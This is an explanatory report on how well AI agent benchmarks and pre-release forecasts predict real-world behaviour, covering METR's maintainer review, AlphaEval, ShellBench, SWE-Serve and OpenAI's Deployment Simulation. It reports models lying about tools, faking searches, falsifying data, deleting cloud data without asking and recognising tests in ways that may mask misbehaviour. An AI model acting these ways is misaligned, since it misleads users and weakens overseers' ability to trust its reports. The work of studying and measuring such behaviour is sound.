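If a grader can pass the same wrong answer five times out of five, someone outside the benchmark has to judge whether its passes are valid. The most direct check is to show work it has already graded to an expert who would have to rely on that work.

### Maintainers and automated tests

In March 2026, METR reported on four open-source maintainers it had paid to review changes that AI agents had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which proposed changes go into a project's software, and these four came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 changes, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and all but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests.

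The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally do. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change, and it mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks because the code was years old. METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents, since nobody had asked the agents to write any.

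The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had merged every one of them. Reviewers evidently differ in taste, so METR compared the agents with the human fixes instead of with a perfect score:

adjusted merge rate = merge rate / 0.68

If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%, because 34% is half the rate for the human fixes. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human fixes pass the tests.

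On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points above their merge rates before the adjustment and 24.2 points above them afterwards. Those two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. If *A* is the average test score and *M* the average merge rate, then

*A* − *M* = 34.9 and *A* − *M*/0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.47*M* = 10.7, so *M* is about 23% and *A* about 58%.

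| | AI-written changes | Human fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 100% |
| Maintainers would merge | 23% | 68% |
| Merge rate after adjustment | 33% | 100% |

METR counted every change that failed the tests as one maintainers would reject. Of the changes that passed, maintainers would merge about 39%, or 58% after the adjustment. METR summarizes this as maintainers turning down roughly half.

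The adjustment is fairly rough. It assumes that a maintainer is as likely to reject a good AI change as a good human one, and it relies on a 68% figure that comes from only 47 fixes. With so few fixes, the true figure could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so the larger gap may partly reflect that person's standards.

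### Why the maintainers said no

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes passed the tests but did not fix the bug or had bugs of their own. Others fixed the bug but broke something else. Many worked but were badly written, for instance because they were too long or did not follow the project's conventions.

How much a rejection matters to a deployer depends on the reason for it. A fix that doesn't work, or that breaks other code, is a failure that the benchmark counted as a success. A clumsy fix that works makes the code harder to maintain, but a company that needs a script for one afternoon may not care. The 24-point gap therefore includes working code that fell short of these projects' standards as well as code that failed.

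Newer models had different problems from older ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also judged more of its passing changes to be broken. With Claude 4 Opus, many changes that would previously have failed the tests now passed, and their only fault was poor quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models, but its test score didn't reflect this.

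METR also converted the results into 50% time horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon, judged by tests | 50% horizon, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by test results but ties for last by maintainers' judgements. METR warns that these horizons are unstable because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length, so the exact order shouldn't be given too much weight. Still, changing the judge can alter the models' ranking as well as their scores.

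The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that had led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, and on scikit-learn the gap was shrinking.

Each agent had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the change and resubmit it. METR does not claim to have found a limit on what agents can do, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. It also thinks the gap makes it a little less surprising that AI slowed down experienced developers in its early-2025 productivity experiment.

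### Tests that are both too strict and too lenient

METR's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found that many of the benchmark's tests reject working fixes. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes across 27 tasks that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected fix on only one task (3.7%).

Both findings can be true. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a good fix. It looked only at tasks its o3 model found hard, where unfair tests are likely to be concentrated. METR counted fixes that failed the tests but a maintainer would still merge. These maintainers rejected 32% of the fixes their own projects had adopted, so a working fix could easily fail both an unfair test and the review. METR would then treat the test's rejection as correct, even though OpenAI would count the task as broken.

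METR's sample was also small and not random, because the 31 changes came from a pilot and a later check. Even in a random sample, one wrong verdict in 27 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16%. At that rate, correcting the wrong failure verdicts would raise the adjusted merge rate by about 10 points, less than half of the gap.

The same tests can fail correct solutions over details the instructions never mention and pass solutions with flaws the tests don't check for. Fixing the overly strict tests would raise scores, but going by METR's evidence, most of the disagreement with maintainers would remain.

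### What is known about 2026 models

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's blind review with models from 2026. SWE-bench Verified would now be a poor benchmark for repeating it. OpenAI's audit suggests that a model can't fairly score above about 84%, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* put Claude Opus 5 at 97% in September 2026.

The closest successor is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers built its tasks from projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says that the grader combines hidden tests with a maintainer's written rubric, which covers style and the project's conventions as well as correct behaviour. AI developers can use it to train agents to write code that maintainers would accept. It is still a weaker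 check than METR's, because the maintainers write their criteria in advance, and an agent may write code that is bad in ways they did not anticipate.

Counting how many AI-written changes real projects merge is no substitute for expert judgement, because a change may be merged without a person having looked at it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-written changes on GitHub get no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews of the rest.

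Even a careful maintainer can only predict whether approved code will hold up. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged changes by coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people. For example, if 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would.

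Some evidence suggests that AI-written code has improved since METR's study. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the changes people now propose to his project involve AI. He says that over the past year AI fixes went from "flat-out wrong or lazy band-aids" to roughly right. This is one maintainer's impression of one project, but it is a reason to treat the 24-point gap as a measurement of 2024 and 2025 models. The gap for current models may well be smaller.

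### AlphaEval: tasks from companies

Benchmark builders have also tried to make tasks more like real work. For *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) spent about a month with each of seven companies and turned work the companies needed agents to do into 94 tasks. The tasks include screening job applicants, choosing circuit boards within a budget and calculating visit dates for clinical trials. The team deliberately kept the original requests vague because working out what a client wants is part of the job.

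The evaluation covered 14 combinations of six models and four scaffolds. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 61.85 in Cursor, 61.31 in GitHub Copilot and 53.45 in Codex.

Lu and colleagues ran the best combination three times and reported a 95% interval of ±1.83, but that figure is the standard deviation of the three runs. A 95% interval for their average would be about ±4.5. The 11-point drop in Codex is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between the other three scaffolds could be noise.

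Most of the drop came from a few kinds of work. Opus 4.6 scored 70 in Claude Code and 46 in Codex on finance, but 83 and 79 on procurement. The overall scores would therefore overstate how much the choice between Claude Code and Codex matters to a purchasing department.

The tasks also exposed faults that a short coding task would not. When a procurement problem had no solution because its constraints conflicted, most responses gave a made-up "best effort" answer instead of reporting the conflict. In the clinical tasks, an agent that picked the wrong first day got every later visit wrong too. Some analyses were sound but scored badly because the company's next piece of software could not read their format.

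The scores are harder to interpret. In one hiring task, the agent must pick exactly six candidates from 24 CVs, and its score depends on how well its picks match the people the company interviewed. If the company also interviewed six, choosing at random would score 25% on average. On the 11 hiring tasks, the 14 combinations scored between 20 and 39. Low agreement could mean either that the agents judge people badly or that the company's own choices were partly arbitrary.

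Lu and colleagues also convert scores into money by multiplying each score by what the work would cost if professionals did it. They value the best agent's output at $110,000 to $165,000. This assumes that work with a score of 64 is worth 64% of the fee, but a client might pay nothing for a trial schedule with one wrong date. To support such a conversion, they would need to compare the scores with how the same agents performed for the companies' customers, and they report no such comparison.

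### ShellBench: everyday requests

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) started from more than 10 million requests people made to personal AI assistants. Software grouped the requests, and developers turned typical ones into 100 tasks. Each task gives the agent a short request and a cluttered workspace, usually with well over a hundred files. Some are out of date, and some are phishing emails.

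An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion, typically seven or eight. More than half the criteria concern safety, such as keeping private information out of a reply. By December 2026, the results covered 84,600 attempts by 19 models in five scaffolds.

| | At least one of three attempts | Average attempt | All three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 59.9% | 42.9% | 26.5% |
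| GPT-6 Astra (highest average) | 75.1% | 62.5% | 48.8% |

If GPT-6 Astra had a 62.5% chance on every task, it would pass all three attempts only 24% of the time. Its actual rate was 48.8%, which is much more consistent, but it is still far too unreliable to be left alone with a person's email. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) adds that some of the variation may come from the grader, which judged each attempt only once.

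Across the 18 models that ran in every scaffold, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of scaffold, with a typical range of 47.9 points across models and 8.3 points across scaffolds. Among the five best models, the ranges were 7.9 points across models and 9.6 across scaffolds. A buyer choosing among the leading models should therefore consider the scaffold at least as carefully as the model. Koc and colleagues caution that they picked those five by their scores, so the pattern may not hold for strong models in general.

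A dinner-planning task shows how much the pass rate depends on the criteria. The agent has to find a restaurant that everyone can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that support its choice. It chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts (98%), but only 220 attempts (26%) passed. Another 518 failed only because the agent left out a source.

Whether those 518 attempts failed depends on the user. They are good enough for someone who wants to book a table, but not for someone who has to justify an expense claim. The request did ask for the sources, so a strict pass mark is reasonable, but a 26% pass rate doesn't mean that the other 74% of attempts would be useless to someone booking a table.

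Requiring agents to meet every criterion also magnifies the effect of the grader's mistakes. In 90 of the tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol checks each criterion, although it is also one of the models being tested. It agreed with human reviewers on 89.9% of 278 sampled decisions. Nobody compared verdicts on whole tasks, but if a grader wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an agent has met, and its errors are independent, a perfect answer to a task with eight criteria fails about 15% of the time. On safety criteria, the reviewers confirmed only 10 of the 17 failures they checked.

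That makes the size of the safety problem uncertain, though the results point to a real weakness. Among attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% broke at least one safety criterion. A user who checked only whether the answer was right would have missed all of these. Some breaches were omissions, such as a plan for the day that did not account for collecting a child from school. Koc and colleagues did not try to measure how much harm any of the breaches would do.

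### SWE-Serve: code that works until someone runs the whole system

A benchmark can also come closer to real use by checking more of what happens after the agent finishes. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) contains 53 tasks built from recent changes to SGLang, an open-source program that runs language models and answers users' requests. For 19 of the tasks, the hidden tests include end-to-end tests, which start a real server, load a model and send it requests as a user would.

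The team graded the same 627 changes with and without the tests that run the whole system. The pass rate was 45.9% with those tests and 69.4% without them, so about a third of the changes that passed every other test failed these. In one task, which added support for a new model, 16 of 33 changes passed all the smaller tests but could not serve the model correctly.

Removing any tests makes a benchmark easier, so Williams and colleagues ran a control. On 12 tasks with 396 changes, they removed 38 end-to-end tests, then removed 38 tests of other kinds from the same tasks, and repeated this with 10,000 random selections. Removing end-to-end tests let an average of 16.1 extra changes pass, compared with 8.0 for the other tests, a difference of 2.1 points in pass rate (interval −0.5 to 4.3). The control supports the idea that end-to-end tests catch problems other tests miss, but much less firmly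 than the 23-point drop suggests.

For a deployer the distinction may not matter much, because a change that can't serve the model is broken whichever test reveals it. SWE-Serve is good evidence that better benchmarks can close part of the gap, since the extra tests caught failures that would otherwise have reached users. Its builders call the standard "production correctness", but the tests run on at most one graphics processor, and no real users send traffic to the result. Williams and colleagues also say that their tests cannot replace review by maintainers. A change could pass every test and still be one that METR's reviewers would have rejected.

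### Realistic and predictive

ShellBench's results don't test whether agents that can handle more realistic scenarios are more effective, although people often take a low score on a realistic benchmark as a truer picture of how agents will perform at work. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, quotes Koc as saying that agents able to handle scenarios closer to personal use are "going to translate to agents that are going to be more effective", which may turn out to be right.

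A benchmark is realistic if its tasks resemble the work (content validity) and predictive if agents' scores on it match how well they later do that work (criterion validity).

The level of a benchmark score means little by itself. Claude Opus 5 gets 97% on SWE-bench Verified, 75% on SWE-Serve and 30% on Terminal-Bench-Science, whose 70 tasks come from scientists' own research. All three benchmarks use real work, and SWE-bench, whose bug reports are genuine, also once seemed very realistic. The scores differ because the tasks differ in difficulty and the graders differ in strictness. A benchmark's builder could lower its scores by adding obscure requirements, but that would not make it better at predicting failures.

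Suppose the lamp shop tests four agents on two benchmarks, one with simple refunds and one with messy, realistic requests. An auditor then checks the agents' live refunds. The numbers are invented.

| Agent | Simple benchmark | Realistic benchmark | Live refunds correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 55% | 97% |
| 2 | 94% | 61% | 93% |
| 3 | 89% | 52% | 90% |
| 4 | 85% | 60% | 84% |

The simple benchmark ranks the agents correctly and comes close to their actual success rates. The realistic one ranks the worst agent second. This could happen if most of the shop's refunds are routine and the realistic benchmark deducts marks for omitting things the shop doesn't need, such as the names of sources. At a shop with many messy requests, the realistic benchmark could easily be the more accurate one. The shop can't tell which benchmark to trust until it has the actual success rates in the last column.

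ShellBench also gives every task equal weight, regardless of how often people make that kind of request, so 42.9% is not an estimate of the share of everyday requests that agents complete.

Agreement between realistic benchmarks would be some evidence that they measure something lasting, but so far they agree only partly. OpenAI's models score lower in Claude Code than in Codex on both AlphaEval and ShellBench. Claude Opus 4.6 scored much lower in Codex than in Claude Code on AlphaEval, but Claude Opus 5.5 scores about the same in both on ShellBench. Newer models and scaffolds may explain the change. If so, a buyer relying on the AlphaEval result would have had outdated evidence within a year.

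A realistic benchmark can help developers find faults before anyone has shown that its scores predict anything. An agent that invents a solution to an impossible procurement problem has a fault worth fixing, whatever its score. Realistic tasks are also a sensible place for deployers to start looking for failures, but the score becomes evidence about live work only when someone records it before launch and compares it with what the agent then does. Some developers have begun to make this kind of comparison with forecasts of their models' behaviour.

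## Forecasts of behaviour checked after release

A developer can check its tests by predicting, before a model's release, how often the model will misbehave, and then counting how often it does. OpenAI does this with a method called Deployment Simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried the method on four GPT-5-series models. Their study is the strongest published evidence that testing can predict behaviour after release, but most of it concerns ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

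### Replaying old conversations

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace one model with another. The method has six steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Remove the old model's reply and everything after it.
3. Have the new model write a reply instead.
4. Have a grader, in this case GPT-5 Thinking, check each new reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. An automated audit also looks for kinds that nobody has listed yet.
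5. Take the share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast for the new model.
6. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

For example, a user may have asked for a train time when the search tool was down. If the old model replied that it couldn't search and the new model makes up a time, the grader records one case of lying about tools.

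The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as hate speech, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The messages are a random sample of real ones, so their mix is close to the operational profile, at least for the weeks they come from. OpenAI's usual safety test instead uses difficult prompts, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave.

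The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026, and forecast what would happen each time one model replaced another. The team made the first two of these three forecasts after the fact. It registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main results use the April forecasts.

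### Did the forecasts get the direction right?

A developer deciding whether to release a model first wants to know whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. The team could compare the simulation with the difficult prompts in 13 cases where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%).

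The simulation's advantage is less secure than those percentages suggest. It comes from five cases, three of which concern extremist content, where the difficult prompts had produced no failures from any model and so gave no direction. Without the extremism cases, the simulation got 9 out of 10 right and the difficult prompts got 7. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right and the difficult prompts got two.

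A developer also can't know before release which rates will change 1.5-fold. Over all 27 comparable cases, including those where little changed, the simulation was right in 20 (74%) and the difficult prompts in 16 (59%). The simulation's accuracy when it forecast a large change is more useful for a release decision. Going by the paper's rounded rates, it forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10.

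### What a 1.5-fold error means

The team measures the size of an error as a ratio, so that forecasting twice the real rate counts the same as forecasting half of it:

error = the larger of (forecast / real rate) and (real rate / forecast)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the forecast is 20 failures per 100,000 replies, an error of that size means the real rate is either about 13 (20 / 1.5) or 30 (20 × 1.5). Half of the forecasts were closer than this and half were further off, some much further.

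| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecasts had a median error of 1.5. If OpenAI had simply assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, the median error would have been about the same, and the largest would have been about 5 instead of 21. In their formal test, Williams and colleagues found no overall gain over reusing the old rates, which are hard to improve on because many rates barely changed between the two models.

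But a developer who reuses old rates cannot predict that a behaviour is about to get worse. Lying about tools more than tripled with GPT-5.4, and the simulation forecast the new rate to within 5%. The rates of 11 kinds of misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold, and for eight of them the simulation's forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was.

The comparison with difficult prompts also depends on the version of the analysis. The March forecasts were closer for seven of nine kinds of content, but chance could explain the overall difference. The April forecasts did clearly better. The team then corrected an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were, which reduced the forecasts' advantage to six of nine kinds. Because Williams and colleagues made this correction after seeing the real rates, they don't treat the final result as confirmation.

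The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. A perfect replay would have reproduced the real rates, but this one did not, mainly because it ran on different software from live ChatGPT. With a perfect replay, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could remove much of the problem.

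Calculator hacking is also the only new behaviour the method has found. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team established only after release that the automated audit would have caught it beforehand. Because this is a single, fairly common behaviour, it is weak evidence that the audit would catch the next new one.

OpenAI has had trouble continuing to check its forecasts against real traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts in April and warned that they sometimes had "significant biases". According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had changed the simulation so much by July that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates. Without that comparison, a forecast is little more useful to a deployer than an ordinary test score.

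### Models that know they are being tested

Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual because it expects to be watched, or worse because it expects its actions to have no consequences. Either way, its behaviour in the test is a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

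Models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Williams and colleagues compared real traffic, replayed traffic and conventional tests, all with GPT-5.2. The first row below shows how often a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified the transcript as a test. The second shows how often the model's own reasoning referred to how someone might grade or monitor the model.

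| | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99% to 100% |
| Reasoned about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

The copy recognised SWE-bench, one of the conventional tests, as a test every time. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Replayed conversations contain few such clues, because real people wrote the messages for their own purposes.

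In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own old conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations begun by an older one, and might notice the change of style. Li and colleagues found that some models' conversations look more like tests than others', even after another model has rewritten the last nine messages. They did not test whether a model notices that the earlier replies aren't its own, and the 5.1% figure doesn't rule out that it does.

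Evidence conflicts on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

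Evaluators who can't tell whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test may have to discount a good result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, a safety lab, in which GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

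### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only the developer has recent private traffic, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to a chatbot in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. When the team replayed 100,000 of these conversations, the average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent traffic. In 64% of comparisons, the team could correctly identify from the replays which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% expected by chance.

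An outside evaluator could therefore use WildChat to estimate roughly how often a chatbot misbehaves. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) added two older models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the estimate is 20 per 100,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 220 per 100,000.

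The public data gave much less accurate forecasts for work involving tools. Sheahan and Carroll picked out the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, and found errors about 37 times larger than for the other kinds. WildChat contains little work involving tools. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

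Public conversations are more useful for comparing companies, because everyone can replay the same ones. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four developers by how often a judge found something wrong with their replies. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking by Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure whether ordinary chats reveal something about serious risks, or whether both rankings mostly reflect everyday faults such as making things up. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's models.

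Only a model's developer can do the last step of the method, which requires counting what happens in real traffic. Other developers could do this for their own models, but none appears to have published forecasts of misbehaviour together with the rates it later measured. Anthropic's closest work is a simulated rerun of a real security incident involving one of its models. Two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often in the rerun, and only after stating that the setting was a simulation. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result means for real use.

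### Agents and simulated tools

Replaying a chat takes little more than its text, but an agent's next step also depends on files, websites and databases, which may have changed since the original conversation. An unreleased agent with access to the live systems could cause the damage the forecast is meant to predict.

OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, the second model writes the response the real tool would probably have given. It has access to the original run, and it can execute commands in a copy of the code from that date, look up past responses from the same tools, and read live services without changing them.

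Williams and colleagues tried this on records of coding work by OpenAI's own staff, drawn from about 120,000 agent runs. A judge model was shown the real continuation and the simulated one and picked the one it judged real. Without the extra information, it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. With it, the figure was 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. In the simulations for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, a newer judge picked the simulated version only about 42% of the time. Either the simulations had become less convincing or the judge had become better at detecting them.

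Even a convincing replay has to predict the rates of behaviour correctly. The GPT-5.6 card contains the nearest thing to a checked forecast for agents. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real use of the new model, it saw "increases of similar magnitude".

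For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged seriously unwanted actions in 34 of Astra's runs, about one in 1,600, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The simulated tools may reintroduce some of the clues to testing that replayed chats avoid. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so expressed awareness doesn't explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness could still contribute to it.

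These forecasts are weak evidence of how the lamp shop's refund agent will behave. OpenAI describes the coding results as a signal about its internal use, and the ChatGPT study excluded business accounts and all traffic from software that other companies build on OpenAI's models. To forecast its agent's behaviour, the shop would have to replay its own traffic in its own scaffold.

### What a replay leaves out

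These forecasts can't reliably measure very rare harms, because a sample may contain too few examples of them. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages, so developers still have to look for rarer failures with tests designed to provoke them.

Old conversations also lack requests that people will make only once a new model can handle them. If the shop's next agent can arrange repairs as well as refunds, the old tickets won't show how it handles repairs. Williams and colleagues tested four fairly similar models, and they warn against assuming that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

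Each replay stops after the new model's first turn, so it doesn't show how the user would have reacted. A customer who gets a blunter answer might argue, and the agent might then give in and pay a refund it shouldn't. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the team's estimates for chat. This is somewhat reassuring, but users often work with agents for much longer than a typical chat lasts.

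The check after release can miss the grader's errors, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the rate measured in real traffic. If the grader misses half of all lies, it might forecast 20 lies per 100,000 replies and then find 20 in real traffic. The forecast would look perfect, but the true rate would be 40. For some kinds of dishonesty, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning to identify intent. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than its predecessor's, so the grader may now miss more of this dishonesty.

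### Misbehaviour and task success

All of these forecasts concern how often a model misbehaves. An agent that refunds the wrong lamp by mistake has done nothing on the list of 20, and an agent that declines every request would do almost nothing on it. The closest item, misrepresenting work completion, covers only failures that the agent presents as successes. The shop therefore can't use a low forecast as an estimate of accuracy or of pass^k.

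Developers can still use the forecasts to decide what to fix before a release. OpenAI also found that when it improved a model's results on tests based on real incidents, the model behaved more safely in use, which suggests that tests drawn from deployment make good targets.

OpenAI says the same method could forecast any property of a deployed model, which would include task success. Grading is the main obstacle, since most real conversations have no answer key. Refunds are easier to grade than most work because the records show what the agent did. The shop could replay last month's requests against a copy of its records, write down the share of refunds it expects to be wrong, and have an auditor count the wrong ones after launch. After several releases, it would know how far off its forecasts tend to be.

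## Surveys and field data on agents in use

The lamp shop would be unusual if it forecast its agent's failures and then audited them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports what companies do in practice, based on a survey and interviews conducted between April and November 2025 with people who build agents. The survey received 306 responses, and the researchers kept the 86 that described an agent already in production or in a pilot. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed agents. Every survey question was optional, so the best-known figures are based on quite different samples.

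| Finding | Sample |
|---|---|
| 68% of agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 60 survey answers |
| 74% of teams rely on human evaluation | 31 survey answers |
| 75% of teams use no benchmark set | 15 of the 20 interviewed teams |

In the survey, 74% of respondents used human evaluation, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used rule-based checks. Respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% includes everyone who used human evaluation at all, although the paper's abstract says they "depend primarily" on it. The 74% is also only 23 people, and they did not come from a random sample, since the team recruited through its own events, courses and professional networks. Even with a random sample of the same size, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

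Teams without a benchmark mostly run A/B tests, which give two versions of an agent to different users and compare the results. They also collect user feedback and monitor the agent at work. Often a person makes the final check, as when an engineer approves each repair the agent suggests. Every interviewed team that uses a model as a judge also uses human reviewers. In two of these teams, experts review the answers the judge rates with low confidence and a random sample of those it rates with high confidence, since those ratings can also be wrong.

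### Are benchmarks unhelpful or missing?

Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 used no test set. The other five had built their own, one from scratch with experts' answers and four from material such as logs and support tickets, so it seems no team relied on a public benchmark.

Most of the reasons the teams gave suggest that suitable benchmarks are missing. Regulated fields have little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Another team builds voice agents with different tools and dialogue for each client, so no single test would fit them all. An agent that handles insurance approvals may get no real feedback until a claim loses money or a patient's approval is late. Seven teams were relying on expert review while they built tests for their own tasks, which suggests they thought testing was useful.

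There is some evidence that public scores are a poor guide even when they exist. One team kept old models running because newer ones broke its workflows. This fits the earlier finding that model rankings depend on the scaffold.

The survey can't show whether benchmarks make agents more reliable, because Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues did not compare failure rates between teams that used benchmarks and teams that didn't. They also studied only agents that had reached a pilot or production, so they would have missed a team whose agent did well on a benchmark and then failed so badly that the company dropped it.

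Newer surveys also find that people check agents' work. eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss* reports on a 2026 survey that drew 1,053 responses from AI engineers. Among teams using agents, 65% let them write data only with a person involved, and 25% gave them full autonomy. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the bank DBS uses chains of 70 to 80 agents to prepare credit memos but leaves the final analysis to its staff. Lorica warns that most such accounts come from vendors or the companies themselves.

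### Releasing changes on automated tests alone

VentureBeat, a technology news site, has asked companies whether they let agents change live systems based on automated tests, with no human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 75% of respondents with autonomous agents allowed this or planned to, and in August, 56% did. *The agent evaluation gap* (Machine Learning Times, 2026) gives the results of an earlier round, and *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (Renascence, 2026) gives the size of the July sample.

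| Round | Respondents | Allow or plan release on automated tests alone | Had a feature pass tests, then fail a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | about two-thirds | about half |
| July | 108 | 75% | 49% |
| August | 140, about 118 with agents | 56% | 61% |

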